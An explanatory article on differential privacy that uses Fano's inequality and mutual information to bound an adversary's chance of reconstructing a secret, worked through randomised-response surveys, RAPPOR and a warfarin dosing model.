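# Bounding an adversary's reconstruction advantage with Fano's inequality and mutual information

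## The guessing game, the baseline and what epsilon promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing information computed from personal data. An organisation releasing a count, a table or a trained machine-learning model adds enough randomness to the computation that nobody who studies the result can be sure what any one person's record contained. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006. The US Census Bureau used it to protect the 2020 census, and engineers use it to train language models on private text.

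A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. The smaller it is, the less the result can depend on any one record. It is much harder to say what a given epsilon means for a particular person. Suppose a hospital publishes a statistic with epsilon equal to 3, and a patient asks how likely a stranger is to work out her diagnosis from it. The answer depends on epsilon, how many diagnoses were possible, how common each one is and what kind of noise the hospital used. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, lets us use these factors to calculate an upper limit on the stranger's chance of guessing right. To apply it, we first need to define the guess exactly.

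### One person, one secret, one release

Suppose outsiders don't know the blood group of a patient at a clinic. Her blood group is the *secret*, an attribute with M possible values (here, M = 4). The clinic runs a randomised procedure, the *mechanism*, on all its patients' records, including hers, and publishes the output, the *release*. An *adversary* reads the release and guesses her blood group.

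Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2023), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, describe the attack as a guessing game. The adversary starts with a *prior*, a probability for each value of the secret. The secret is drawn at random from that prior, the mechanism runs on the dataset containing it, and the adversary sees the release and guesses. The adversary wins only by guessing the exact value. If the secret is an age of 49, a guess of 50 loses just as a guess of 40 does. Guo and colleagues suggest using age bands where near misses matter.

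The adversary in this game knows how the mechanism works, what every other record contains and everything about the patient except the secret, but doesn't know the mechanism's random numbers. Few real attackers know so much. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) defend the assumption as a worst case in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*. They argue that it covers even an attacker who planted some of the other records, and that a limit on this adversary's success also holds for anyone who knows less.

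*Success* is the probability that the guess is right, averaged over the prior and the mechanism's randomness. On its own it misleads. If 5% of patients have some condition, an adversary who calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time and need not open the release at all. The comparison has to start from the *baseline*, the success rate of the best guess from the prior alone, which equals the largest prior probability. Guo and colleagues then rescale the difference:

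advantage = (success − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

An adversary who always names the commonest value has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. (If the baseline is already 1, there is no secret left to protect.)

Kulynych and colleagues define advantage as success minus baseline. *Percentage-point gain* is a better name for that difference, because it and the advantage as defined here can rank attacks in opposite orders. An attack that raises success on the 5% condition from 95% to 97% gains 2 points, but its advantage is 0.4 because it removes two fifths of the baseline's errors. On a secret with ten equally likely values, an attack that raises success from 10% to 40% gains 30 points, but its advantage is only 0.33.

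### Pure, approximate and Rényi differential privacy

Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A mechanism A satisfies ε-differential privacy (ε-DP, or "pure" differential privacy) if, for all neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′) ∈ S)

The labels D and D′ are interchangeable, so the inequality holds in both directions. At ε = 0 the patient's record has no effect on the release. At ε = 1 it can make some output 2.7 times as likely, at ε = 3 about 20 times, and at ε = 10 about 22,000 times.

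Some authors define neighbours by adding or removing a record instead of replacing one. The guessing game needs replacement, because the datasets the adversary is choosing between all contain the patient and differ only in her blood group. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so an epsilon quoted for the add-or-remove definition can double under replacement.

Approximate differential privacy, or (ε, δ)-DP, leaves some slack:

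Pr(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

δ limits the chance of an output that is possible under D and impossible under D′, which would rule out D′ completely. People often mistake it for the probability that the release shifts the odds by more than e^ε, an error that Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. Suppose some output has probability 3% under D and 1% under D′, and e^ε = 2. A δ of 1% is enough to satisfy the inequality, since 3% = 2 × 1% + 1%, but under D an output that triples the odds turns up 3% of the time. With δ = 1/n, the definition permits a mechanism that picks one of n people at random and prints that person's whole record, which is why the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. Many common mechanisms cannot fail in this way. Adding Gaussian noise to a count, for instance, satisfies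 the definition for a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and Kifer and colleagues warn that a single pair from the curve describes it poorly.

Rényi differential privacy replaces the worst-case ratio with an average. Write P and Q for the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets. For a chosen order α above 1, the definition requires

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_Q((P/Q)^α) ≤ γ

where E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q. A high order gives more weight to the outputs with the most extreme ratios, and as α grows without limit the condition turns into pure ε-DP with ε = γ. As α falls towards 1, the left-hand side becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(P/Q) over outputs drawn from P. The γ of successive releases simply add up at a fixed order, which makes this version convenient for bookkeeping, though Kifer and colleagues concede that γ is hard to interpret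 by itself.

### Epsilon as a cap on the odds

Epsilon is usually interpreted in terms of betting odds. Kifer and colleagues explain that adding the patient's record to the data can multiply an adversary's odds of guessing her secret by at most e^ε, even if the adversary knows everyone else's records. To derive the corresponding limit on probabilities, let p be the prior probability of some value v, and q its probability after the adversary has seen a release y.

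1. By Bayes' rule, q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × Pr(y | v)/Pr(y | not v).
2. Pr(y | not v) is an average over the other values of the secret, each one changed record away from v, so under ε-DP the last ratio is at most e^ε.
3. Hence q/(1 − q) ≤ e^ε · p/(1 − p), which rearranges to q ≤ e^ε·p / (1 − p + e^ε·p).

This is the *odds bound*, and it holds for every output. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) prove a slightly different form of it as part of a more general theorem in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*. Replacing p with the baseline also bounds the adversary's probability of success, because no value of the secret has a higher prior than the baseline.

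| Prior probability | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.995% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 69.1% | 99.96% |
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 0.20% | 68.8% |

The bottom row applies to a four-digit PIN chosen at random, where the baseline is 0.01%. It also applies to a disease that affects one person in 10,000, but there it limits how strongly the adversary can come to suspect that someone has the disease. The baseline for guessing whether someone has it is 99.99%, since "healthy" is the best guess.

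An epsilon of 3 protects the PIN well but barely protects the coin-flip secret. At 10, even the PIN looks exposed. Kulynych and colleagues report that keeping epsilon below 10 is a common rule of thumb in deep learning, yet attacks on real models do far worse than the right-hand column allows. Swanberg and colleagues cite training runs with epsilons between a hundred and a billion where the best reconstruction attacks still failed. They caution that a failed attack proves little, because a better one may succeed. Part of the gap between the bound and actual attacks arises because the odds bound describes the worst output, not the average one.

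An example adapted from Kifer and colleagues shows this. The secret is a yes-or-no diagnosis with even odds, and the mechanism publishes the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one otherwise. The ratio of probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1. The odds bound caps the adversary's success at 75%, and an adversary who believes the published answer achieves exactly that. If the mechanism publishes two such answers with independent noise, the epsilons add up to 2.2, the factor becomes 9, and the cap rises to 90%. The two answers agree with probability 10/16, and the adversary can then be 90% sure. With probability 6/16 they disagree, and the adversary can only guess at random. Average success is 10/16 × 90% + 6/16 × 50% = 75%, the same as with one answer. When a release combines many noisy answers, the worst case can become extremely unlikely, and a bound based only on the worst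 case then becomes a correspondingly looser guide to average success.

### What an adversary can come to believe

The definitions of differential privacy constrain an algorithm, while a *semantic* guarantee limits what an adversary can come to believe or guess, which is closer to what the patient wanted to know. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed an appealing semantic guarantee, that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without that access.

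No useful release can meet that standard. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) introduces its proof with an example. Suppose a person's exact height is sensitive, and an adversary has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little until a statistical agency publishes average heights by nationality. The adversary can then work out Gross's height, whether or not she was in the data.

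The general proof replaces the remark with a coded hint. In its simplest form, the secret is one bit, and the published figure is equally likely to be odd or even. Someone who knows both gives the adversary the secret bit if the figure is even and the opposite bit if it is odd. This hint reveals nothing about the secret on its own, but the adversary can decode it once the figure is published, using the figure's parity as the key. Adding noise to the release does not prevent this, because Dwork and Naor use error-correcting techniques that recover the same key from any sufficiently accurate answer. The construction needs published answers that are hard to predict in advance, which is close to requiring that the release be useful. Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived", and one is not to be expected in practice, but the result does rule out a promise of the kind Dalenius wanted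 if it must hold against every possible prior.

This is consistent with the odds bound, which holds for any prior on the secret, because the two cases differ in what else the adversary knows. The eavesdropper in the parable learns the average height from the release. A strong adversary has every other record and could already have computed the average, so anything the average implies about Gross is part of the prior before the game begins.

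Less contrived priors cause the same problem, and the standard example is smoking. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, imagine a health insurer who doesn't know that smoking is linked to lung disease. A clinical study establishes the link, and the insurer raises premiums for smokers, including those who took no part in the study. Dwork (2011) describes Mary, a smoker who is harmed by the finding because her premiums rise, but also helped because she joins a programme to quit. Kifer and colleagues cite an actual cohort study of smoking and cancer that ended in 1972. It supports an unwelcome inference about any chain-smoker born later, even though that person's data cannot have been in the study. A privacy standard that counted such inferences as leaks would forbid discovering the link between smoking and disease.

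Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore compare two sets of beliefs that an adversary could hold after a release. The adversary starts with any prior over whole datasets and updates it by Bayes' rule in each of two games. In the real game, the mechanism runs on the true data. In the hypothetical game, it runs on the same data with one person's record replaced by a fixed default. Privacy fails for this person if the two sets of beliefs are far apart. The insurer's new view of smokers is nearly the same in both games, so it is not a privacy failure. Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that a mechanism with (ε/2)-DP keeps the adversary's probability for any dataset within a factor e^ε across the two games, and that the probabilities of any event then differ by at most e^ε − 1. Conversely, this semantic privacy implies differential privacy with a somewhat larger parameter, for small ε. The bound on the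 difference is only informative for strong privacy, because e^ε − 1 passes 1 when the mechanism's own parameter, ε/2, reaches about 0.35.

Kifer and colleagues replace the person's record with a random draw from what the adversary would believe about her after seeing everyone else's data, instead of a fixed default. Under full ε-DP, the two beliefs about her record then differ by a factor of at most e^ε, compared with e^(2ε) for the fixed default.

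Their version also explains why the guessing game can measure success against the prior, although Kifer and colleagues object in general to comparing beliefs before and after a release. An adversary who already knows all the other records learns nothing from the hypothetical release, so their belief afterwards is exactly the prior. Any success this strong adversary has above the baseline therefore comes from the patient's own record. A less informed attacker would have lower success but might show a larger gain, because part of the gain would come from learning facts about smokers in general.

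The attacker's prior may also be wrong. Kifer and colleagues describe an attacker who is certain that 99 people in a dataset are not Hispanic and believes there is a 1% chance that the hundredth, the target, is. In fact, all 100 are Hispanic. The mechanism adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the count of Hispanic people and releases 101.3. The attacker thinks the true count must be 0 or 1. Both are very far from 101.3, but 1 is so much more likely than 0 to produce that output that the attacker's belief that the target is Hispanic jumps from 1% to nearly 100%. Pure ε-DP prevents even this kind of imaginary breach, while Gaussian noise does not, though a sensible attacker would question the prior instead. The problem cannot arise in the guessing game, because the secret is drawn at random from the prior and the adversary is right about everyone else.

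### Counting a leak in nats

The odds bound follows the worst output. The route through Fano's inequality uses an average, and needs a unit for uncertainty. The *entropy* of a secret X with probabilities p₁, …, p_M is

H(X) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_M log p_M)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A secret whose value is certain has entropy 0, and a yes-or-no secret with even odds has ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the most that two values allow. The *conditional entropy* H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the adversary sees the release Y. The *mutual information* is the reduction:

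I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

In the diagnosis example, the odds are even and the published answer is true three times in four. Either answer moves the adversary's belief to 75% to 25%, which has an entropy of 0.562 nats. The mutual information is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131 nats. A second noisy answer raises it to 0.230 nats, even though the adversary's success rate stays at 75%.

The adversary can also gain information that doesn't improve the guess. Suppose 5% of patients have the diagnosis, and a single answer is published with the same noise. A published "yes" raises the adversary's belief from 5% to 13.6%. The best guess is still "no", so success stays at 95% and the advantage is zero, even though the mutual information is 0.026 nats. But if the mutual information is zero, the release is independent of the secret, and no adversary can beat the baseline.

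Kasiviswanathan and Smith give a reason not to define privacy as small mutual information. The earlier mechanism, which picks one of n people and prints their record, exposes somebody completely in every release. Yet with 1,000 people and independent yes-or-no secrets at even odds, the mutual information between the release and any one person's secret is under 0.001 nats. That figure still gives a valid limit on average success, since a strong adversary attacking a person named in advance succeeds 50.05% of the time against a baseline of 50%, but it doesn't mean that the person the mechanism picks is protected.

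Fano's inequality limits how often any adversary can guess the secret correctly, given the prior, the number of possible values and a cap on mutual information.

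## A ten-option survey answer under randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 as a way to ask people about things they would rather not admit. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014) write in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* that it gives each respondent plausible deniability. In the version that *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) describes, the respondent draws a sealed envelope containing either the sensitive question or a harmless one, and the interviewer records the answer without knowing which question was asked.

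Suppose a survey asks people which of ten parties they voted for, and an app randomises each answer before sending it. With probability 1 − q the app reports the true answer. Otherwise it reports one of the M = 10 parties chosen uniformly at random, which may be the true one. With q = 0.5, the report is true with probability 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and it names each of the nine other parties with probability 0.05. The largest ratio between these probabilities is 11, so the mechanism satisfies ε-DP with ε = ln 11, about 2.40. The pollster can still work out the totals. If 30% of respondents voted for a party, about 20% of the reports will name it (half of the 30%, plus 5% from the random picks), and the pollster can reverse this arithmetic to recover the 30%.

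Suppose also that the adversary considers all ten parties equally likely, so the baseline is 0.1. The best strategy is to believe the report, which succeeds with probability 0.55, so the advantage is (0.55 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.5. For any q, the same calculation gives an advantage of exactly 1 − q. Knowing other people's answers doesn't help, because the app uses only one person's answer. Since we know the exact advantage, we can see how much each step of the Fano method loses.

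### Fano's inequality and its proof

Robert Fano derived his inequality in the early 1950s while teaching a seminar at MIT. Let X be the secret, Y the release, and t the probability that the adversary's guess is wrong. Then

H(X|Y) ≤ h(t) + t·ln(M − 1)

where h(t) = −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability t. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it as two questions. Someone who has the guess and wants to know the secret can first ask whether the guess is right, which resolves an uncertainty of h(t). If the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction t of the time, they must also ask which of the other M − 1 values is the true one, and that uncertainty is at most ln(M − 1).

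In the proof, G is the guess and E is an error indicator, equal to 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right.

1. Anyone who knows G and X also knows E, so including E adds no uncertainty: H(X|G) = H(X, E|G).
2. The uncertainty about a pair is the uncertainty about one member plus what then remains about the other: H(X, E|G) = H(E|G) + H(X|E, G).
3. Knowing the guess cannot increase the average uncertainty about E, so H(E|G) ≤ H(E) = h(t).
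4. If E = 0, the secret equals the guess and no uncertainty remains. If E = 1, the secret is one of M − 1 other values, with entropy at most ln(M − 1). Averaging the two cases gives H(X|E, G) ≤ t·ln(M − 1).
5. The adversary works out G from Y, so G cannot contain more information about the secret than Y does: H(X|Y) ≤ H(X|G).

Combining the steps gives the inequality. It holds for every adversary, regardless of computing power, because the proof doesn't depend on how the adversary arrives at G.

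### From a cap on information to a cap on success

The conditional entropy H(X|Y) equals H(X) − I(X;Y). The prior alone fixes H(X), so the mechanism affects only the mutual information. If we know that I(X;Y) is at most some number μ, then

H(X) − μ ≤ h(t) + t·ln(M − 1)

The right-hand side is 0 when t = 0 and rises to ln M at t = 1 − 1/M, the error rate of a blind guess among M equally likely values. The inequality fails when t is too small, so the smallest t that satisfies it, t*, is a lower limit on every adversary's error rate. The success rate is at most 1 − t*, and with p* as the baseline, the advantage is at most (1 − t* − p*)/(1 − p*).

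Guo and colleagues turn this into a short procedure, their Algorithm 1. It takes the cap μ, the number of values M and the prior, and begins by computing the baseline and H(X). If μ is at least H(X), it returns an advantage of 1, because a release with that much information could identify the secret completely. Otherwise it finds t* by binary search between 0 and 1 − 1/M, repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains t*. It then converts t* into an advantage. (One inequality sign in the paper's derivation points the wrong way, but the algorithm is correct.)

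For the survey, H(X) = ln 10 ≈ 2.303 nats. Suppose we know only that the mutual information is at most 1.199 nats, a figure derived below. The left-hand side is then 1.104. At the first midpoint, t = 0.45, the right-hand side is 1.677, so the inequality allows an error rate of 0.45 and t* is at most 0.45. At the next midpoint, t = 0.225, the right-hand side is only 1.028, which rules out that error rate. Continuing the search between 0.225 and 0.45 gives t* = 0.248, so no adversary succeeds more than 75.2% of the time.

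We can do better by calculating the mutual information exactly. Whatever the report, the adversary's updated belief is 0.55 for the party it names and 0.05 for each of the others, so

H(X|Y) = −0.55 ln 0.55 − 9 × 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 1.677 nats

and the mutual information is 2.303 − 1.677 = 0.626 nats. With this value as μ, t* is exactly 0.45, and the bound on success is 0.55. That is the true success rate.

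Many texts give a simpler form of the inequality for equally likely values, which replaces h(t) with its maximum, ln 2, and M − 1 with M. It rearranges to

success ≤ (I(X;Y) + ln 2)/ln M

This bound needs no search, but it is weaker. For the survey, it limits the success rate to 0.573 with the exact mutual information and to 0.82 with the cap of 1.199. Even for a release that reveals nothing, it allows a success rate of 0.30, three times the baseline. Scarlett and Cevher warn that it is meaningless for a secret with only two values, since the limit on success is never below 1. Guo and colleagues solve the full inequality numerically because an earlier closed-form bound from Fano's inequality was too loose to be practical.

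*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) compares published reconstruction bounds and distinguishes this limit on exact guesses from bounds on distortion, which is how far a guess is from the truth.

### Getting the cap from a privacy parameter

The exact calculation was possible because there are only ten possible secrets and ten possible reports. A trained model has an enormous number of possible outputs, and the analyst often has only a privacy parameter. Guo and colleagues give a theorem that uses this parameter to bound the mutual information. In the simplest case, Rényi DP of order 1, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions on any two neighbouring datasets is at most γ, then I(X;Y) ≤ γ. Cuff and Yu (2016) had already proved this case by the same argument in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*.

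Let P_x be the distribution of the release when the secret is x, p_x the prior probability of x, and P̄ the average of the P_x weighted by the prior. P̄ is the distribution an adversary who knows only the prior expects the release to follow.

1. The mutual information is the average divergence from P̄: I(X;Y) = Σ p_x D(P_x‖P̄).
2. D(P_x‖P̄) is the average of log P_x − log P̄ over outputs drawn from P_x. The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. Replacing log P̄ with the average of the log P_x′ therefore cannot make the result smaller: D(P_x‖P̄) ≤ Σ p_x′ D(P_x‖P_x′).
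3. P_x and P_x′ are the outputs on datasets that differ in one person's record, so each D(P_x‖P_x′) is at most γ. So is any average of them, and therefore I(X;Y) ≤ γ.

The second step is the convexity of the divergence, and it is where the survey loses most. Take two parties, A and B. The report names A with probability 0.55 if the respondent voted for A and 0.05 if she voted for B, and the reverse holds for a report of B. The other eight reports are equally likely in both cases and contribute nothing. The divergence is

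0.55 ln 11 − 0.05 ln 11 = 0.5 ln 11 ≈ 1.199 nats

This value agrees with the general formula that Harrison and Manurangsi (2025) derive for randomised response in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*. It is almost twice the true mutual information. Cuff and Yu describe the difference geometrically. If the distributions P_x are points on the edge of a ball, the mutual information corresponds to the ball's radius, while the theorem uses the largest distance between two points. Here each point is 0.626 nats from the centre and 1.199 nats from every other point.

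A little of the loss is easy to recover. Scarlett and Cevher list a version of the bound that stops after the second step and averages the divergence over all pairs instead of taking the largest. In one pair in ten, both parties are the same and the divergence is zero, so the cap falls to 0.9 × 1.199 = 1.079 nats and the bound on success falls to 0.715.

The loss is much greater if the analyst knows only that the mechanism satisfies ε-DP. The log of the probability ratio never exceeds ε, so neither does its average, and the mutual information is at most ε. Here ε is 2.398 nats, which is more than the secret's entire entropy of 2.303, so the cap does not rule out a release that reveals the vote completely, and Algorithm 1 returns an advantage of 1. Cuff and Yu give the smallest possible cap on the divergence under ε-DP, which simplifies to ε·(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). For the survey this is 2.00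 nats, which lowers the bound on success to 0.951. Harrison and Manurangsi note that yes-or-no randomised response attains this worst case. The ten-option version leaks less at the same ε, but a bound for all ε-DP mechanisms must also hold for the two-option one.

Kairouz and colleagues ask which mechanism reveals the most information at a given ε, because they want the pollster to learn as much as possible while respondents keep their protection. They prove that the best mechanism always belongs to a family they call staircase mechanisms, in which the probabilities of any output under two different secrets are either equal or differ by a factor of exactly e^ε. With ten equally likely options and ε = ln 11, the maximum mutual information for any mechanism is 0.660 nats. By Fano's inequality, an adversary's probability of guessing the secret correctly is therefore at most 0.564.

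| What the analyst uses | Cap on mutual information (nats) | Bound on success | Bound on advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mutual information | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Largest leak of any mechanism with this ε | 0.66 | 0.564 | 0.52 |
| Divergence averaged over all pairs of answers | 1.08 | 0.715 | 0.68 |
| Largest divergence between two answers | 1.20 | 0.752 | 0.72 |
| Largest divergence that ε-DP allows | 2.00 | 0.951 | 0.95 |
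| ε itself | 2.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Odds bound | none needed | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Every row except the last applies Fano's inequality, so those rows differ only in their caps on the mutual information. The odds bound gives the exact answer from ε and the baseline alone. Swanberg and colleagues prove that their version of it is tight when the prior is close enough to uniform, as it is here. An analyst who knew only ε would do better to use the odds bound than Fano's inequality. However, the row for the largest leak also uses only ε and the prior, and it comes within 1.4 percentage points of the true value, so the looseness comes from the generic conversion of ε into nats rather than from knowing only ε.

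The crudest cap, I(X;Y) ≤ ε, remains loose under stronger privacy. At q = 0.9 the app reports a random party nine times out of ten, and ε is only 0.75, well below the secret's entropy of 2.303 nats. The cap now limits the adversary's success rate, but only to 0.60, while the true rate is 0.19. Using the largest divergence between two answers as the cap instead gives a limit of 0.233.

### Why Fano's step loses nothing here

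Fano's inequality holds with equality when every inequality in its proof does. Step 3 is an equality if the guess is equally likely to be correct whatever its value, and step 4 is an equality if the remaining M − 1 values are equally likely when the guess is wrong. For step 5 to be an equality, the guess must retain everything the release revealed about the secret.

Randomised response with a uniform prior meets all three conditions. The adversary's guess is the report itself, so it keeps all the report's information. The guess is right with probability 0.55 whichever party it names. If it is wrong, the other nine parties are equally likely, because the app chose its random party independently of the true one. Guo and colleagues verify the equality algebraically for every q below 1. In the example, h(0.45) is 0.688 and 0.45 × ln 9 is 0.989, which add up to the 1.677 nats of uncertainty that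 remain after the report.

They also ran a simulation with M = 10 equally likely values. For a range of q between 0 and 1, they drew a secret, applied randomised response, and had an adversary guess the most probable value given the output. They repeated this 100,000 times to measure the advantage, which matched the Fano bound computed from the exact mutual information and fell to zero at q = 1. The standard error of a success rate near 0.55 is about 0.16 percentage points with this many trials. Since the advantage is known to be 1 − q, the simulation only checks the calculation. It was more useful for Gaussian noise, which they tested in the same way, because they had to estimate the mutual information by sampling.

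The same plot includes the bound from their general theorem, which uses the Rényi DP parameter in place of the exact mutual information. It is consistently lower than two earlier bounds, though all three are well above the simulated advantage. One of the earlier bounds, by Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, limits success to (e^γ/M)^((α−1)/α) under Rényi DP of order α with parameter γ. At q = 0.5, this bound is about 0.79 with the best choice of α, compared with 0.752 from the order-1 theorem. The comparison leaves out the odds bound, which would have matched the true curve.

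### Uneven priors and other mechanisms

How tight the bound is depends on the prior. Suppose one party has a prior probability of 50% and the other nine share the rest equally, with q still 0.5. Believing the report remains the best strategy and still succeeds 55% of the time, but the baseline has risen to 50%, so the advantage is only 0.10. The exact mutual information is now 0.472 nats, and Fano's inequality gives upper bounds of 0.68 on success and 0.37 on the advantage. When the report names a small party, that party has a probability of 39% and the popular one 32%, so the wrong answers are far from equally likely and step 4 overestimates the uncertainty.

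The odds bound does worse with this prior, at 0.917. The adversary does reach that confidence when a report names the popular party, but 70% of reports name one of the others, and the best guess is then right only 39% of the time. The odds bound was as good as the exact Fano bound with an even prior, and much easier to compute. Fano's inequality is better with the uneven prior because it works with averages, if the analyst can calculate the mutual information.

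Changing the mechanism can also open a gap between the Fano bound and the adversary's actual success rate. At ε = ln 11, the mechanism that leaks the most information, 0.660 nats, reports two parties instead of one, and the pair includes the true party 73% of the time. It leaks more than randomised response, but the adversary must still choose between the two parties and is right only 37% of the time, against a Fano bound of 56%. When the guess is wrong, the other party in the pair is much more likely than any of the remaining eight.

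Google's Chrome browser uses a method called RAPPOR to detect security problems, and its basic form shows the same effect. As Harrison and Manurangsi describe it, the mechanism writes the answer as a row of bits, one for each option, with a 1 for the true option and 0 for the rest. It then flips each bit independently with probability 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1). With ten equally likely options and ε = ln 11, this probability is 23%, and the resulting row usually contains several 1s. The mutual information is 0.56 nats, so Fano's inequality gives a bound of 0.52. The odds bound is 0.55, as before, and an adversary reaches that confidence when the row contains exactly one 1, which happens 13% of the time. Overall, the best guess is right 31% of the time.

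## A patient's gene type and a warfarin dosing model

Randomised response adds noise to each person's answer before anyone collects it. A hospital already holds its patients' exact records, so it can train a model on them and add noise only to the finished model.

Warfarin is a blood thinner that prevents strokes. Too low a dose lets clots form, too high a dose causes bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Variants of the VKORC1 gene explain about 27% of the variation in dose, according to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*. The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium (IWPC) pooled data on more than 5,700 patients, which researchers have used to build models that predict a patient's dose from genes, age, height, weight, race and other medicines.

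*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) showed that an attacker can use such a model to infer a patient's gene type from their dose. The attacker has the model and knows the patient's stable dose and some background information. The attacker tries each gene type in the model, checks how well the predicted dose matches the real one, and weights each type by how common it is. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 type is right 36% of the time, while the attack was right up to 58% of the time. It was only about 3 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients. Most of the gain came from the general relationship between genes and warfarin dose that the model captures. The guessing game leaves out this kind of gain, as it does the insurer's inference about smokers.

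### Three candidate models

Guo and colleagues test their bound on the same gene, using a set-up from *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten, 2021). It trains on 80% of 4,819 IWPC records, each with 14 features. The model is a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The mechanism, *output perturbation*, computes the exact weights, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each one, and publishes the noisy weights.

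The secret is one patient's VKORC1 type, which is CC, CT or TT. These types have frequencies of 0.367, 0.339 and 0.294 in the data, so the baseline is 36.7%. A strong adversary knows all the other data and can train the model three times, once with each type in the patient's record. This gives three candidate sets of weights, w_CC, w_CT and w_TT. The published weights w are one of these plus noise, and the adversary has to work out which.

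The simplest attack picks the candidate closest to w. This is the most likely candidate if the three types are equally common. An adversary who also uses the frequencies p_m picks the type m that minimises

‖w − w_m‖² − 2σ² ln p_m

With little noise, the distances decide the guess. With a lot of noise, the second term dominates and the attack always guesses CC.

### Mutual information under Gaussian noise

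The mutual information has no simple formula here because the adversary expects w to follow a mixture of three Gaussian distributions, but the general theorem used for the survey still gives an upper bound. Two Gaussian distributions with the same σ and centres a distance d apart have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of d²/(2σ²), so the mutual information is at most Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the largest distance between two candidates. This bound grows without limit as σ shrinks, even though the mutual information can't exceed the secret's entropy of 1.09 nats.

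Guo and colleagues prove a better cap for Gaussian noise:

I(X;Y) ≤ −Σ p_m ln(p_m + (1 − p_m)·e^(−Δ²/2σ²))

They take it from a known bound on the entropy of mixtures, but it also follows from a small change to the proof of the general theorem. That proof compares the output distribution P_m for each secret with the average P̄, and replaces the logarithm of P̄ with an average of logarithms, weighted by the prior. Any other weights φ_l that add up to 1 also give a valid bound:

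D(P_m‖P̄) ≤ Σ φ_l [D(P_m‖P_l) + ln(φ_l/p_l)]

Setting φ_l = p_l gives the old step. The best choice makes φ_l proportional to p_l·e^(−D(P_m‖P_l)), which puts more weight on the candidates closest to m. The right-hand side then becomes −ln Σ p_l·e^(−D(P_m‖P_l)). The divergence is 0 when l = m and at most Δ²/2σ² otherwise, so averaging over m gives the new cap. This cap never exceeds the entropy of the secret, however small σ is.

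The alternative is to estimate the mutual information by Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a gene type from the prior, adds noise to the matching candidate, and computes the log of the ratio between the densities P_m and P̄ at the resulting point. The average over many draws approaches the true mutual information. But an estimate from a finite number of draws can be too low, which would make the Fano bound too low as well. Only the formula is a proven bound, so an analyst who wants a guarantee from simulation has to add a margin for sampling error. In Guo and colleagues' ten-value test of Gaussian noise, the bound from simulation closely followed the success of the best attack. They used the formula for the warfarin model.

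Suppose, for illustration, that the three candidates are all exactly σ apart:

| What the analyst uses | Mutual information (nats) | Bound on success |
|---|---|---|
| General theorem, Δ²/2σ² | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cap for Gaussian noise | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Estimate of the true value | 0.15 | 0.61 |

The best attack succeeds about 55% of the time. The cap for Gaussian noise is clearly better, but it is about twice the true mutual information, and adding more noise does not close that gap.

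### The experiment

Guo and colleagues ran three attacks at a range of noise levels: the closest-candidate attack, its variant that uses the gene frequencies, and the "informed adversary" attack of Balle and colleagues. In the third, the adversary knows the other patients' records but not the target's other attributes.

The attack that uses the frequencies did best, and its advantage fell towards zero as the noise grew. The other two ended up with a negative advantage, because an attack that ignores the prior is close to guessing at random when the release contains almost no information. If it guesses each type equally often, it is right a third of the time, for an advantage of (0.333 − 0.367)/0.633 = −0.05. Always guessing CC, without using the model, would give an advantage of zero.

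The Fano bound was above the advantage of all three attacks at every noise level. At σ = 0.1 it was close to 0.1, while the model's error on test patients had risen only moderately. An advantage of 0.1 means the adversary is right 43% of the time instead of 36.7%. It corresponds to a mutual information of only 0.016 nats, which the formula gives when the candidates are at most 0.22σ apart.

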